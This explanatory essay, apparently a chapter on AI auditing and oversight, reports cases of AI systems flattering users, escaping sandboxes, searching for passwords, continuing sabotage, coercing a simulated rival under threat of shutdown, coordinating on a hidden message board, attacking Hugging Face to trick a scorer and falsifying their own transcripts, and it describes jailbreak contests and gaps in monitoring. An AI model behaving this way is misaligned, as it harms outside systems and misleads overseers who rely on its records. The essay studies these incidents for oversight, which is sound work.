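Auditing games vary what a few reviewers can see of a model. A public release gives only black-box access, but it reaches millions of people, who use the model in ways its testers never tried. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that had done well in most of its tests, and within days the public noticed a flaw in it.

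### The update that flattered its users

OpenAI began releasing the update to GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users were talking to, on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version praised almost any idea, however impractical or harmful. It also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. AI researchers call this eagerness to please sycophancy. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and many asked it for very personal advice.

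VentureBeat (2025) reported that users, AI experts and former executives voiced concern. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation, which reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI uses several reward signals to score a model's answers during training, and the update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one, and OpenAI believes the update weakened the main signal, which had limited sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memories of past conversations and recent information. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone.

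### What OpenAI's testers had noticed

OpenAI explained the failure twice. In OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which came out on 29 April, the company said it had relied too much on short-term feedback, and it promised to let more users test models before release. Three days later, in OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it disclosed that some of its own testers had sensed a problem before the launch. The update had gone through four kinds of check:

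- **Automated tests** of the model's abilities and behavior generally gave good results.
- **Safety tests** dealt mostly with harm that a malicious user might do, so they were not designed to catch a model that flattered ordinary users.
- **A trial with a small number of users** compared the new version with the old one. The users seemed to like the new one.
- **Expert testers** spent time talking to the model. Some of them said it "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy.

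OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and some of its researchers were studying whether users became emotionally reliant on the model. But its release process didn't include a test for sycophancy. The update scored well, though a few people were uneasy about it. OpenAI launched it because users in the trial had liked it, and later said this was "the wrong call."

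If the first explanation is right, OpenAI needed more testers; if the second is right, it needed to listen to the ones it had. The trial gives reason to doubt that more testers alone would have helped. It already involved a small crowd of users, but it misled OpenAI because the company judged their reactions by ratings, preferences and usage. A user who enjoyed being flattered counted in the update's favour. The thumbs-up button had already introduced the same bias into the model's training, so the trial was a poor check on it. With ten times as many users, OpenAI would probably have been more confident in the wrong conclusion.

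After the release, people could describe the problem in their own words and show one another the model's responses. They also tried the model on a much wider range of personal problems. The public therefore identified the flaw and showed how serious it was, which the expert testers had not managed to do. By then, OpenAI had already exposed everyone to it.

OpenAI could probably have found the flaw without the public if it had delayed the launch, asked the uneasy testers for examples, and written a test for a risk it already knew about. In a blog post, the software developer Simon Willison thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and the user trial over the testers' impressions, which he and OpenAI both called "vibe checks" (Willison, 2 May 2025).

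That is easier to say in hindsight. The newsletter Interconnects estimated that a company looks at hundreds of signals before a release, and noted that odd models are common in development and that it can be very hard to tell what is wrong with them. OpenAI did not report how often its testers had been uneasy about updates that turned out to be harmless. If this happened with every second update, stopping each time would seriously slow releases. But a few days' delay would have done little harm compared with releasing a harmful update to hundreds of millions of people.

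OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to let concerns about behavior block a launch even when the scores were good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early and give direct feedback. Such a trial could provide much of the feedback that came from the public in April 2025, while putting far fewer people at risk.

### Two rounds against one safeguard

In external red-teaming, people outside a company try to make a model or its safeguards fail so that the company can fix the weaknesses they find. Some companies invite chosen specialists, and some open the task to anyone.

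Anthropic did both with the safeguard described in its paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a set of programs that screen what users send to a model and what it writes back to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants had a list of forbidden questions and looked for a universal jailbreak, which here means a single method that gets detailed answers to all of them.

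| | Invited round | Public round |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 | 339 |
| Length | 2 months | 7 days |
| Estimated effort | More than 3,000 hours | About 3,700 hours |
| Forbidden questions | 10 | 8 |
| Top prize for a universal jailbreak | $15,000 | $20,000 |
| Universal jailbreaks found | 0 | 1 |

For the first five days of the public round, in February 2025, nobody got answers to all eight questions. Four entrants did in the last two days, by which time participants had held more than 300,000 chats with the model. Anthropic judged that one of the four, a team of two, had a universal method and that another method was borderline.

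The numbers are too small to show that the public did better than the specialists. If people find one universal jailbreak every 3,700 hours on average, a group that searches for 3,000 hours will find none 44% of the time. The invited round's lack of successes was also weaker evidence of safety than it may have seemed, because finding none in 3,000 hours is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true rate as high as one per 1,000 hours.

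The conditions also differed. The invited participants attacked a prototype that refused too many harmless requests to be practical, while the public attacked an improved version. The public had fewer questions to get through. They learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real criminal would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the safeguard unchanged all week, although in ordinary use the company could have watched for repeated attempts and fixed weaknesses.

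The public figure matches the number of people who got past the first question, so it may also leave out those who tried and failed there. Bug bounty records have a similar gap.

### A contest with 1.8 million attempts

Gray Swan AI, a security company, ran a much larger contest with the British government's AI Security Institute from 8 March to 6 April 2025. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break their rules in 44 simulated jobs, such as shopping assistant. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, about one in 29, and participants got the models to commit every kind of violation the contest listed. The prize money came to $171,800, less than $3 per success.

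Far fewer attempts would have been enough to show that the models could fail. If each attempt had a one-in-29 chance of success and the attempts were independent, 100 of them would have produced at least one success 97% of the time. The other 1.8 million attempts helped show how failures varied and how far they spread across models. Methods that worked against the most resistant models tended to work against the others too, and models from the same company had similar weaknesses. More capable models were not consistently harder to attack.

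The 62,000 successes represent far fewer than 62,000 separate flaws, since some participants reused one method across many tasks and models. The success rate also can't be compared directly with Anthropic's, because Gray Swan counted any single violation, while Anthropic wanted one method that defeated a specialised safeguard on every question.

Together, the contests suggest that how much extra testers help depends on how rare the flaw is, as the detection formula predicts. A few dozen people would have found plenty of failures in Gray Swan's contest. Anthropic's safeguard withstood thousands of hours of testing before someone found a universal method, so each additional group of testers still had a reasonable chance of finding something new.

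The organizers of both contests told participants what kind of failure to look for. Finding GPT-4o's sycophancy, which few people were looking for, would not have won a prize in either contest.

Gray Swan's contest also included several unreleased models, and participants did not know which model they were attacking. A company can therefore have many strangers test a model before launch without telling them whose it is, although the testers get only black-box access.

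### GPT-2 and the first staged release

Staged access means giving a model to a few chosen users or testers first, then to more people in steps. OpenAI drew wide attention to it in February 2019 with GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text. OpenAI published only a small version at first, citing the risk that people would use the model to mass-produce deceptive or abusive writing. It published larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Meanwhile, some researchers complained that they could not check the danger of a model they did not have. Two recent Brown University graduates built and released their own copy of the full model that August, so the delay gave OpenAI only about six months of control.

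### Who received Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic used staged access for a more dangerous model, Claude Mythos Preview. Without human help, the model could find unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers and write working attacks on them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives these abilities as the main reason for not releasing the model to the public, and says the company's own safety policy did not require the decision.

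About 50 organisations received the model through the Project Glasswing programme. The AI vendor WaveSpeed lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among them. The organisations could use the model only for cybersecurity, and were meant to find and repair vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had a similar tool. In June, Anthropic predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that many other AI developers would have comparable models within six to 12 months.

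By then the partners had found more than 10,000 serious software flaws, though repairs lagged far behind discoveries. But their task was to use Mythos Preview to examine their own code, not the model itself. The partners included fifty organisations with thousands of engineers, but far fewer people were looking for flaws in the model.

Anthropic partly made up for this by publishing its test results, which let readers check its reasoning, though they could not repeat the tests. According to the newsletter article *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the document describing the model ran to 244 pages and was the first Anthropic had published for a model it was not selling to the public.

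### What came to light at each stage

The document gives an unusually detailed record of who found which flaws in the model:

| Stage | Who was looking | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Researchers, using summaries by an older model | Rare attempts to get around network restrictions |
| 24-hour review before wide internal use | A small team from several departments | Invented steps in its work, and greater skill at hiding side tasks |
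| Internal use from 24 February | Anthropic's staff and automated monitoring | A few dozen significant incidents |
| Outside testing | Andon Labs and other groups | Ruthless business tactics, and a tendency to continue sabotage |
| Trial use by outside partners | A small number of customers | No serious incidents |

Anthropic had not required such a review for earlier models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* calls it an important detail that others had overlooked. The team ran about a dozen kinds of tests, found no sign that the model was pursuing hidden goals, and recommended going ahead.

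The worst behavior appeared only afterwards. In one test, an early version of the model escaped from a restricted computer, as instructed, but then posted details of its method on obscure public websites without being asked. Another time, a researcher asked the model to stop one evaluation, and it stopped everyone's similar evaluations too. In other cases the model searched for passwords it was not supposed to have, published an employee's internal code, or hid changes it had made without permission.

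Anthropic gave several reasons why the review had missed this. The automated tests could not convincingly imitate very long working sessions. The team had only a day, so it focused on blatant failures. Only a small group had access to the model, so it was used for fewer kinds of task than it later was across the company. This last reason is direct evidence that flaws can be missed when few people have access, and it comes from a company that had limited access for safety.

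The number of interactions also mattered. Early versions broke a rule and then tried to conceal it in fewer than one in 100,000 interactions. At a rate of exactly one in 100,000, a review of 10,000 interactions has about a 10% chance of including a case, while a review of a million will almost certainly include one. Anthropic needed people doing real work to find these cases, but its own staff provided enough interactions without a public release. Its computers were exposed to the behavior while it was learning about the problem.

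As with GPT-4o, there had been a warning. The model had tried to get around network restrictions in about 0.05% of training episodes. Anthropic saw this but did not know whether it would carry over to real use. In its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the company acknowledged errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes, which it thought would be unacceptable with more capable models. It also changed how it trained Mythos Preview and saw no equally severe misbehavior in the final version.

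Andon Labs, an outside tester, had an early version of the model run a simulated vending-machine business that would be shut down if it didn't outperform its rivals. The model made a competitor dependent on it for supplies, then threatened to stop supplying it unless it followed the model's pricing. Two earlier Claude models did nothing comparable. Anthropic had done little testing of this sort and regretted not giving Andon Labs the final version.

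Other outside testers gave Mythos Preview a record of work in which an AI had already begun to undermine safety research. One early version continued the sabotage in 12% of cases and a later one in 7%, compared with 3% for Claude Opus 4.6, the previous leading model. When Mythos Preview continued, its output did not match its written reasoning in 65% of cases, compared with 5% for Opus 4.6. The testers cautioned that a model might never face this situation in real use, because something would first have to start the sabotage.

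The trial with outside partners is weak evidence that the model was safe, because the trial was small and many of the worst behaviors were rare. The restricted release also removed one source of information. Anthropic rewards outsiders for finding ways around its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons, but it said this programme would keep using its publicly available models.

### The people left out

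Willison, the developer who had criticised OpenAI a year earlier, supported the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026), arguing that if the model could find serious vulnerabilities in every major operating system, the software industry needed time to prepare.

The strongest complaint about excluding organisations is that attackers also target software that doesn't belong to large technology companies. A hospital or water company outside Project Glasswing benefited when a partner repaired software they both used, but it could not scan its own systems with the model. Anthropic conceded much of this in June, when it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. It said that power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware had not been well represented at first, and that hundreds of thousands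 of organisations and individuals would eventually need such tools.

Safety testers were still among the groups to be added later. Some had already tested the model at Anthropic's invitation, but researchers without an invitation had no access. Nardo had the same complaint about unreleased models in general. Cryptographers were in a similar position when Anthropic used the model to attack HAWK.

Every added organisation also gives thieves another target, so the new partners had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before they got access. The risk of theft is a good reason to be slow in sharing a tool for breaking into computers, but a weaker reason to keep out a safety researcher who could work on Anthropic's own servers, under supervision and with the most dangerous abilities blocked.

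### Staging by safeguard

Anthropic soon changed its approach. On 9 June 2026 it released one model under two names, as Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, but requests on some dangerous topics went to an older, weaker model. Claude Mythos 5 lacked some of these safeguards and was available only to a small group of vetted organisations.

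Three days later the American government barred foreign nationals from using either model, a restriction that ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* attributes to the Department of Commerce. Anthropic could comply only by switching both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said it understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

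Before the launch, government bodies, private firms and Anthropic's own teams had attacked those safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic said the newly reported method was narrow and had exposed only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. The government's letter gave no details of its concern, so outsiders had only Anthropic's account. The government later lifted the controls, and Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations. The episode does support Dario Amodei's point about revoking access, since Anthropic withdrew both models within hours, while OpenAI could not have recalled GPT-2 after publishing it.

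More serious problems with Mythos 5 came to light in July, and customers did not find them. Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real companies' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public library, and 15 systems installed it. It then used credentials leaked from one of those systems to enter a security company's database. Anthropic's audits before release had given no warning of misbehavior this severe.

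Anthropic found three of these incidents by searching about 141,000 test records. It found a fourth, from January 2026, only in August, while gathering records for METR, the nonprofit that tests frontier models. A search of 481 million records found no others as bad. Public access would not have revealed any of the four, because the evidence was in private test records and the models were running without the safeguards that customers get. The British AI Security Institute, which had tested Mythos 5 separately, reported another incident.

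Anthropic again released one underlying model under two names, offering it to everyone with safeguards and to vetted users with fewer safeguards (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 9 November 2026). Anthropic chose the first partners itself, but security teams and life scientists can now apply for this less restricted access through verification programmes (Anthropic, *Claude Mythos 5.2*).

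This is considerably better for finding flaws than the release of Mythos Preview was. Millions of people can notice sycophancy, dishonesty or recklessness in Fable 5.2, and what they notice will often apply to Mythos 5.2 too. But the safeguards hide much of what the model would do in cybersecurity and biology, so only Anthropic, its invited testers and the vetted organisations can look for flaws there.

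## OpenAI's agents and the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026

An unreleased model can harm people outside the company that built it, and it has no public users to notice its flaws. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a closed test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion while it was happening, but OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible only a week after the break-in ended.

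Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release and only a few of its staff used. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now public. OpenAI was using a set of problems called ExploitGym to measure how well the models could attack software. It had switched off the filters that stop customers from using its models for such attacks, so no customer could have come across the same behavior.

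### What the victim saw and what the developer saw

The agents reached the internet on 8 July. Early on Saturday 11 July they got their first confidential data from a Hugging Face server, and that afternoon they began running their own commands there. Hugging Face locked them out on Monday 13 July and announced the intrusion three days later.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the detection to a system that uses language models to pick out real threats from many minor security signals. Staff then ran AI agents over a log of more than 17,000 events and reconstructed the attack in hours instead of days. The staff could tell that the intruder was an autonomous system of AI agents, but not which model powered it.

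Hugging Face first tried to analyse the log with closed commercial frontier models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own computers. Hugging Face did not present this as an argument against safeguards, but its experience shows that a defender may need a model that no other company can restrict.

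On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. Two days later, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its own research network. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert. According to the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August, nothing at that point suggested a link to Hugging Face.

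OpenAI's staff discovered the link on 20 July, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence, which gave it a clue to the source, but only OpenAI had the records that connected the attack to a particular model and test. OpenAI announced on 21 July that it was responsible.

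OpenAI found out partly by chance. Agents attacking OpenAI's own systems set off the alert of 19 July. According to OpenAI, those attacks had nothing to do with how the agents got into Hugging Face. If the agents had left OpenAI's network alone, the company might have taken longer to find out. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first public statement that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally." That was true of the activity on OpenAI's network, but a reader could easily have concluded that OpenAI had noticed the attack on Hugging Face by itself. The August report clarified the order of events.

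### Earlier signs inside OpenAI

OpenAI's staff had seen the agents misbehave several times before July 19. The August report describes these occasions:

| Date | What staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI describes no response |
| 27 June | Responders traced a security alert to agents in an ExploitGym test, which were using a message board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
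| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of an internal service | They took the service offline, rebuilt it and reported the vulnerability to its developer |

OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day.

Two groups of employees had come across a message board by the end of June, but OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about it or understand how much it mattered. OpenAI conceded that some of these signs "could have triggered an earlier response." At Chernobyl, too, the reactor's designers had known about a danger that its operators did not understand.

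The decision of 27 June looks worse now than it probably did then. OpenAI had told the agents to hack software, so it had reason to expect signs of hacking. Models also often cheat on tests, so staff may have seen another case as routine. But the alert concerned activity outside the task that OpenAI had set, and stopping one test would have been a minor setback.

### Three outsiders read the evidence

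OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to examine how the agents had behaved. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe what they learned in six days at OpenAI's offices. The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the data came from its last week.

The original plan was for a two-day visit. The investigators began with about 80 transcripts, which record an agent's actions and written reasoning, and had about 285 by the end of the first visit. On a second visit, they worked out that these covered only a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI checked and estimated the share at roughly 30%. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied more transcripts, bringing the total to about 1,300, which covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message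 board.

The extra data changed the findings. A two-day investigation would have missed two facts that the investigators discovered only on their third visit. The first was that a name that kept appearing in the messages, which they had taken for a phase of some project, belonged to an agent that had sent other agents hundreds of assignments. The second was that some agents had managed to falsify parts of their own transcripts.

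Wijk and colleagues concluded that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the unreleased research model.

In July, OpenAI reported that the models broke into Hugging Face to get the solutions to their test. According to Wijk and colleagues, however, the agents already had a way to produce the correct answer to any of the tasks. They expected an automated scorer to check how they had obtained it, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

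A company could stop agents from stealing answers by keeping the answers out of reach, but this would not stop agents that already have the answers from trying to deceive whoever is grading them.

### Where the two reports disagree

OpenAI and the outside investigators published their reports on the same day. OpenAI's technical report drew on the investigators' work but still described the agents as trying to find solutions online. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's text before publication, so they had no chance to object.

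The reports also differ on whether the agents' tampering affected OpenAI's records. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it had observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of false entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they had. All of these were small tests and easy to spot, and the agents said they aimed to fool the scorer, not people. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different records. Either way, agents have altered some transcripts, which matters to anyone who relies on them to detect misbehavior.

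OpenAI's report covers much that the other report does not, including the signs in May and how the behavior developed in training. OpenAI found that cheating became more common in training runs that contributed to the research model, and that the model sometimes earned rewards for it. OpenAI had many more records, and only OpenAI could have found this.

It also found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 problems (22%), and that these made up 93% of the problems agents discussed on the message board. ExploitGym's creators had estimated that 30% to 40% of the problems could not be solved in the intended way, and agents given those problems had the most reason to look for a way to cheat.

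Neither report gives the full instructions given to the agents. Forlini noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI had left them out, and that OpenAI's report was less technical than the one Hugging Face had published in July. However, Wijk and colleagues established that the instructions told agents to use only one specified vulnerability, so the agents were not simply following instructions.

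### A participant helped with the investigation

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), far too much for three people to read in six days. The investigators had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, do most of the reading. They used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided.

Wijk and colleagues acknowledged that the model made mistakes they did not catch for some time, and that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. It also produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which they could check only in part. They could not rule out that it had lied to them. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Cotra said the investigators did not think it had, but there was no way to confirm this. Greenblatt half-jokingly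 called the exercise a "slop-vestigation", after "slop", a common word for careless AI output.

The model that read the transcripts may have shared a blind spot with some of the agents it was reading about, because they were copies of the same model. The simplest findings, such as the number of messages and the dates of the main events, are probably the most reliable. Judgments about what the agents intended, or how deceptive they were, depend more on the model's summaries, which may have been too charitable. A second model from another developer could have provided a check. OpenAI was very unlikely to send its confidential transcripts to a rival, but it could have let the investigators run an open-weight model on its own computers, as Hugging Face had done a few weeks earlier.

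### Who set the terms

OpenAI chose the dates and agreed with the investigators on seven questions. Six resembled questions METR had previously proposed for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the test itself had contributed to the behavior. The questions did not cover whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, or how well OpenAI had responded.

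The investigators could not run the research model, which OpenAI said its own researchers could no longer use either. They could publish the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other information that was not already public. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI let them quote only 30 excerpts of the agents' reasoning word for word, down from more than 100 in their private version.

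Critics objected online that an investigation is not independent if the company being investigated chooses the questions and can edit the answers. They added that METR and Redwood depend on OpenAI's goodwill for access to future incidents.

METR had addressed part of this in the report. Wijk and colleagues wrote that METR's work relies on good relationships with companies, and that some of their drafting and redaction decisions were influenced by the concern that a harsh experience might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. They still stood by their conclusions. They had accepted no payment apart from the computing credits, and said OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted in the text.

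That admission supports the critics' point about incentives. But the investigators contradicted OpenAI on the motive and reported tampering that OpenAI had played down. When they wrote in their drafts that their data was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and they got much more. The terms seem to have restricted their questions more than their conclusions. That is still a serious limit, because it left OpenAI as the only source on why its staff had not acted on the signs in May and June.

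### How much of the delay was due to secrecy?

Nearly eight weeks passed between the first sightings in late May and the alert of 19 July. Secrecy toward outsiders does not explain why OpenAI's own employees failed to act on what they saw. Confidentiality inside the company may have kept the team in May from telling the right people, but OpenAI has not said so.

The misbehavior was also visible in the transcripts. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents. If there were 30,000, the 1,200 on the message board made up 4% of them, and someone who checked 75 transcripts at random would have had a 95% chance of finding at least one of those agents. If there were 100,000, the same chance would have required checking about 250 transcripts. Nobody could have read that many long transcripts in a few days, but a monitoring model could have scanned them, and the agents often wrote openly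 about what they were doing.

OpenAI already used models to monitor the written reasoning of its internal coding agents, but had paid less attention to research and tests. It has since extended this monitoring, and says the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, though OpenAI now knows what to look for. According to METR, one of its employees and a Redwood employee later spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities.

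OpenAI also now expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. Under that rule, staff would probably have stopped the test of 27 June.

Secrecy may have slowed the response to the attack. Hugging Face could not have known that OpenAI was running large hacking tests that weekend. If it had, it might have called OpenAI on 13 July, when it locked the agents out. Instead, OpenAI connected the attack to its agents only on 20 July. A call on 13 July would have come too late to prevent the break-in, but it might have prevented agents from gaining administrator-level control of part of OpenAI's own computing systems on 19 July.

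An earlier warning could have helped Hugging Face more. In May, agents had already used exposed credentials to write to its website. OpenAI has found no link between those events and the July attack, and it is unclear when its staff learned of the May events. Still, if Hugging Face had known that OpenAI's agents were getting out and using its services, it would have had a reason to watch for them.

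OpenAI disclosed its responsibility within a day of discovering it, but took longer to give details. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives were demanding more information, and that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had avoided journalists' questions about the incident. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, called for "radical transparency" and asked OpenAI to release the details for others to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Delangue had a grievance over the attack, and also a commercial interest in openness, because Hugging Face's business depends on open models.

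There were good reasons not to publish everything at once. The agents had exploited vulnerabilities in software that other companies also use, and its developer needed time to fix them. The investigation was also still changing, and the motive OpenAI gave in July did not hold up. These reasons apply much less to the dates of the attack, which Fortune said neither company had yet given. They also do not explain why OpenAI excluded its own response from the outside investigation.

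### Who found the other incidents

OpenAI reviewed its records and found a few other cases in which its models had used exposed credentials to enter accounts on outside services. Some were part of the Hugging Face attack, and others occurred in different tests. OpenAI said it was notifying the services directly.

Searches of old test records also uncovered most of Anthropic's comparable incidents. According to The Decoder, METR had documented dozens more cases of agents acting against their developers' or users' intentions, across all the major AI companies, in its *Frontier Risk Report*. METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony about this pattern on 30 September.

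Hugging Face could detect the attack because the agents acted conspicuously on its servers. If an agent only opens a company's account and reads it, the company may see nothing unusual, especially if the agent uses a valid password. The developer's records may then be the only evidence. METR argued in October that developers should protect the tools that produce those records as carefully as their most critical security systems, because AI systems are starting to cover up misbehavior.

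## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

When the only evidence of a flaw is in a developer's own records, outsiders have to go inside the company to read it. An embedded evaluator belongs to an outside organization but works inside an AI company, with nearly the same access as its employees. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to admit embedded evaluators. On 5 November, METR published what it had learned inside Anthropic, which had made it remove some of the evidence.

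### From short tests to confidential documents

Outside access began with tests shortly before a release. OpenAI says it has supported independent tests of early model versions since it launched GPT-4 in 2023. In 2024 critics complained online that real outside auditing of AI companies barely existed. METR, an outside evaluator, had said that it lacked the access for a proper evaluation and did not want to be seen as officially overseeing the companies. By October 2025 it was reviewing Anthropic's confidential risk report, which is a written argument, with evidence, about how dangerous the company's models are (*Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025).

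Anthropic had argued in a report that its Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 models posed very little risk of sabotage leading to a catastrophe. METR read the full report alongside the public version, a draft critique by an internal Anthropic team, and samples of test data. It also interviewed key employees and asked whether anyone had blown the whistle about the report. METR agreed that the risk was low, but thought Anthropic was too confident that a model's written reasoning would reveal bad intentions, since a model might act on a misaligned goal without stating it. An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant problems and the final version listed three, partly because Anthropic had addressed some of them.

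Anthropic cut little from the public version of that report, mostly details of how it trains models and filters their data. METR judged the cuts reasonable but asked for a summary of one removed passage, which explained how Anthropic had ruled out a dramatic jump in capability between two models. Anthropic added some of this information.

METR was more critical of a later report, finding in May 2026 that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from models that automate AI research (METR, 2026). For the *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR staff saw five passages missing from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report accordingly.

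Also in early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR reported that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, no company had removed anything important to the report's conclusions.

The Hugging Face attack strengthened the argument for embedding outside evaluators in AI companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development.

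### The terms at Anthropic

Dario Amodei made Anthropic's promise in a 12 September essay that also called for the industry to slow down. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that he named METR as a suitable evaluator.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees would work in its offices, using company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, stressed that Anthropic could not veto what they published. It could, however, require narrow redactions, which remove information from the evaluators' published reports.

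Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares the METR team to resident bank examiners, who work for a regulator but have desks inside the bank. Anthropic says it can't publish material that would help malicious people or commercially sensitive material, such as facts about computing power and training. It also says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they examine. Anthropic has also taken on SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, but with less access and narrower rights to publish than METR.

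### Eleven weeks of work

METR had started well before the announcement. From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people studied only whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

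That comes to about 1,100 working hours, roughly a third of the time that Anthropic's invited testers had spent attacking one of its safeguards. The METR team got more information than it had expected, though Anthropic could refuse individual requests. The team did not ask to try the unreleased models and had no access to them. By contrast, outside testers can usually question a model but get little information about how the company made it or uses it.

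METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, taking March 2024 to October 2025 as the baseline. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, meaning those with answers that a program or another model can grade. Most of the team agreed with it, but not everyone. Part of the evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges scores from many tests into one scale:

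| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |
| Main analysis of Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing the index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis including other developers' models | 1.4 times |

The 95% interval allows for errors in each model's score but not for the choice of models, so it makes the main result look more certain than it is. METR suggested that the figure of 1.4 may be lower because Anthropic's older scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later improvement, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

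METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase. If so, without AI's help Anthropic would have been improving its models at only about 1.2 times the old rate. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but it was much less sure of the 80% figure. Anthropic's researchers disagreed about AI's share.

With inside access, METR could learn when each model became available to most Anthropic employees and place models the company never released on the same timeline as the public ones. The newest unreleased models made a lasting change of pace look more likely than a single jump. Someone who followed only public launches would have seen that evidence later, or not at all if the models never came out.

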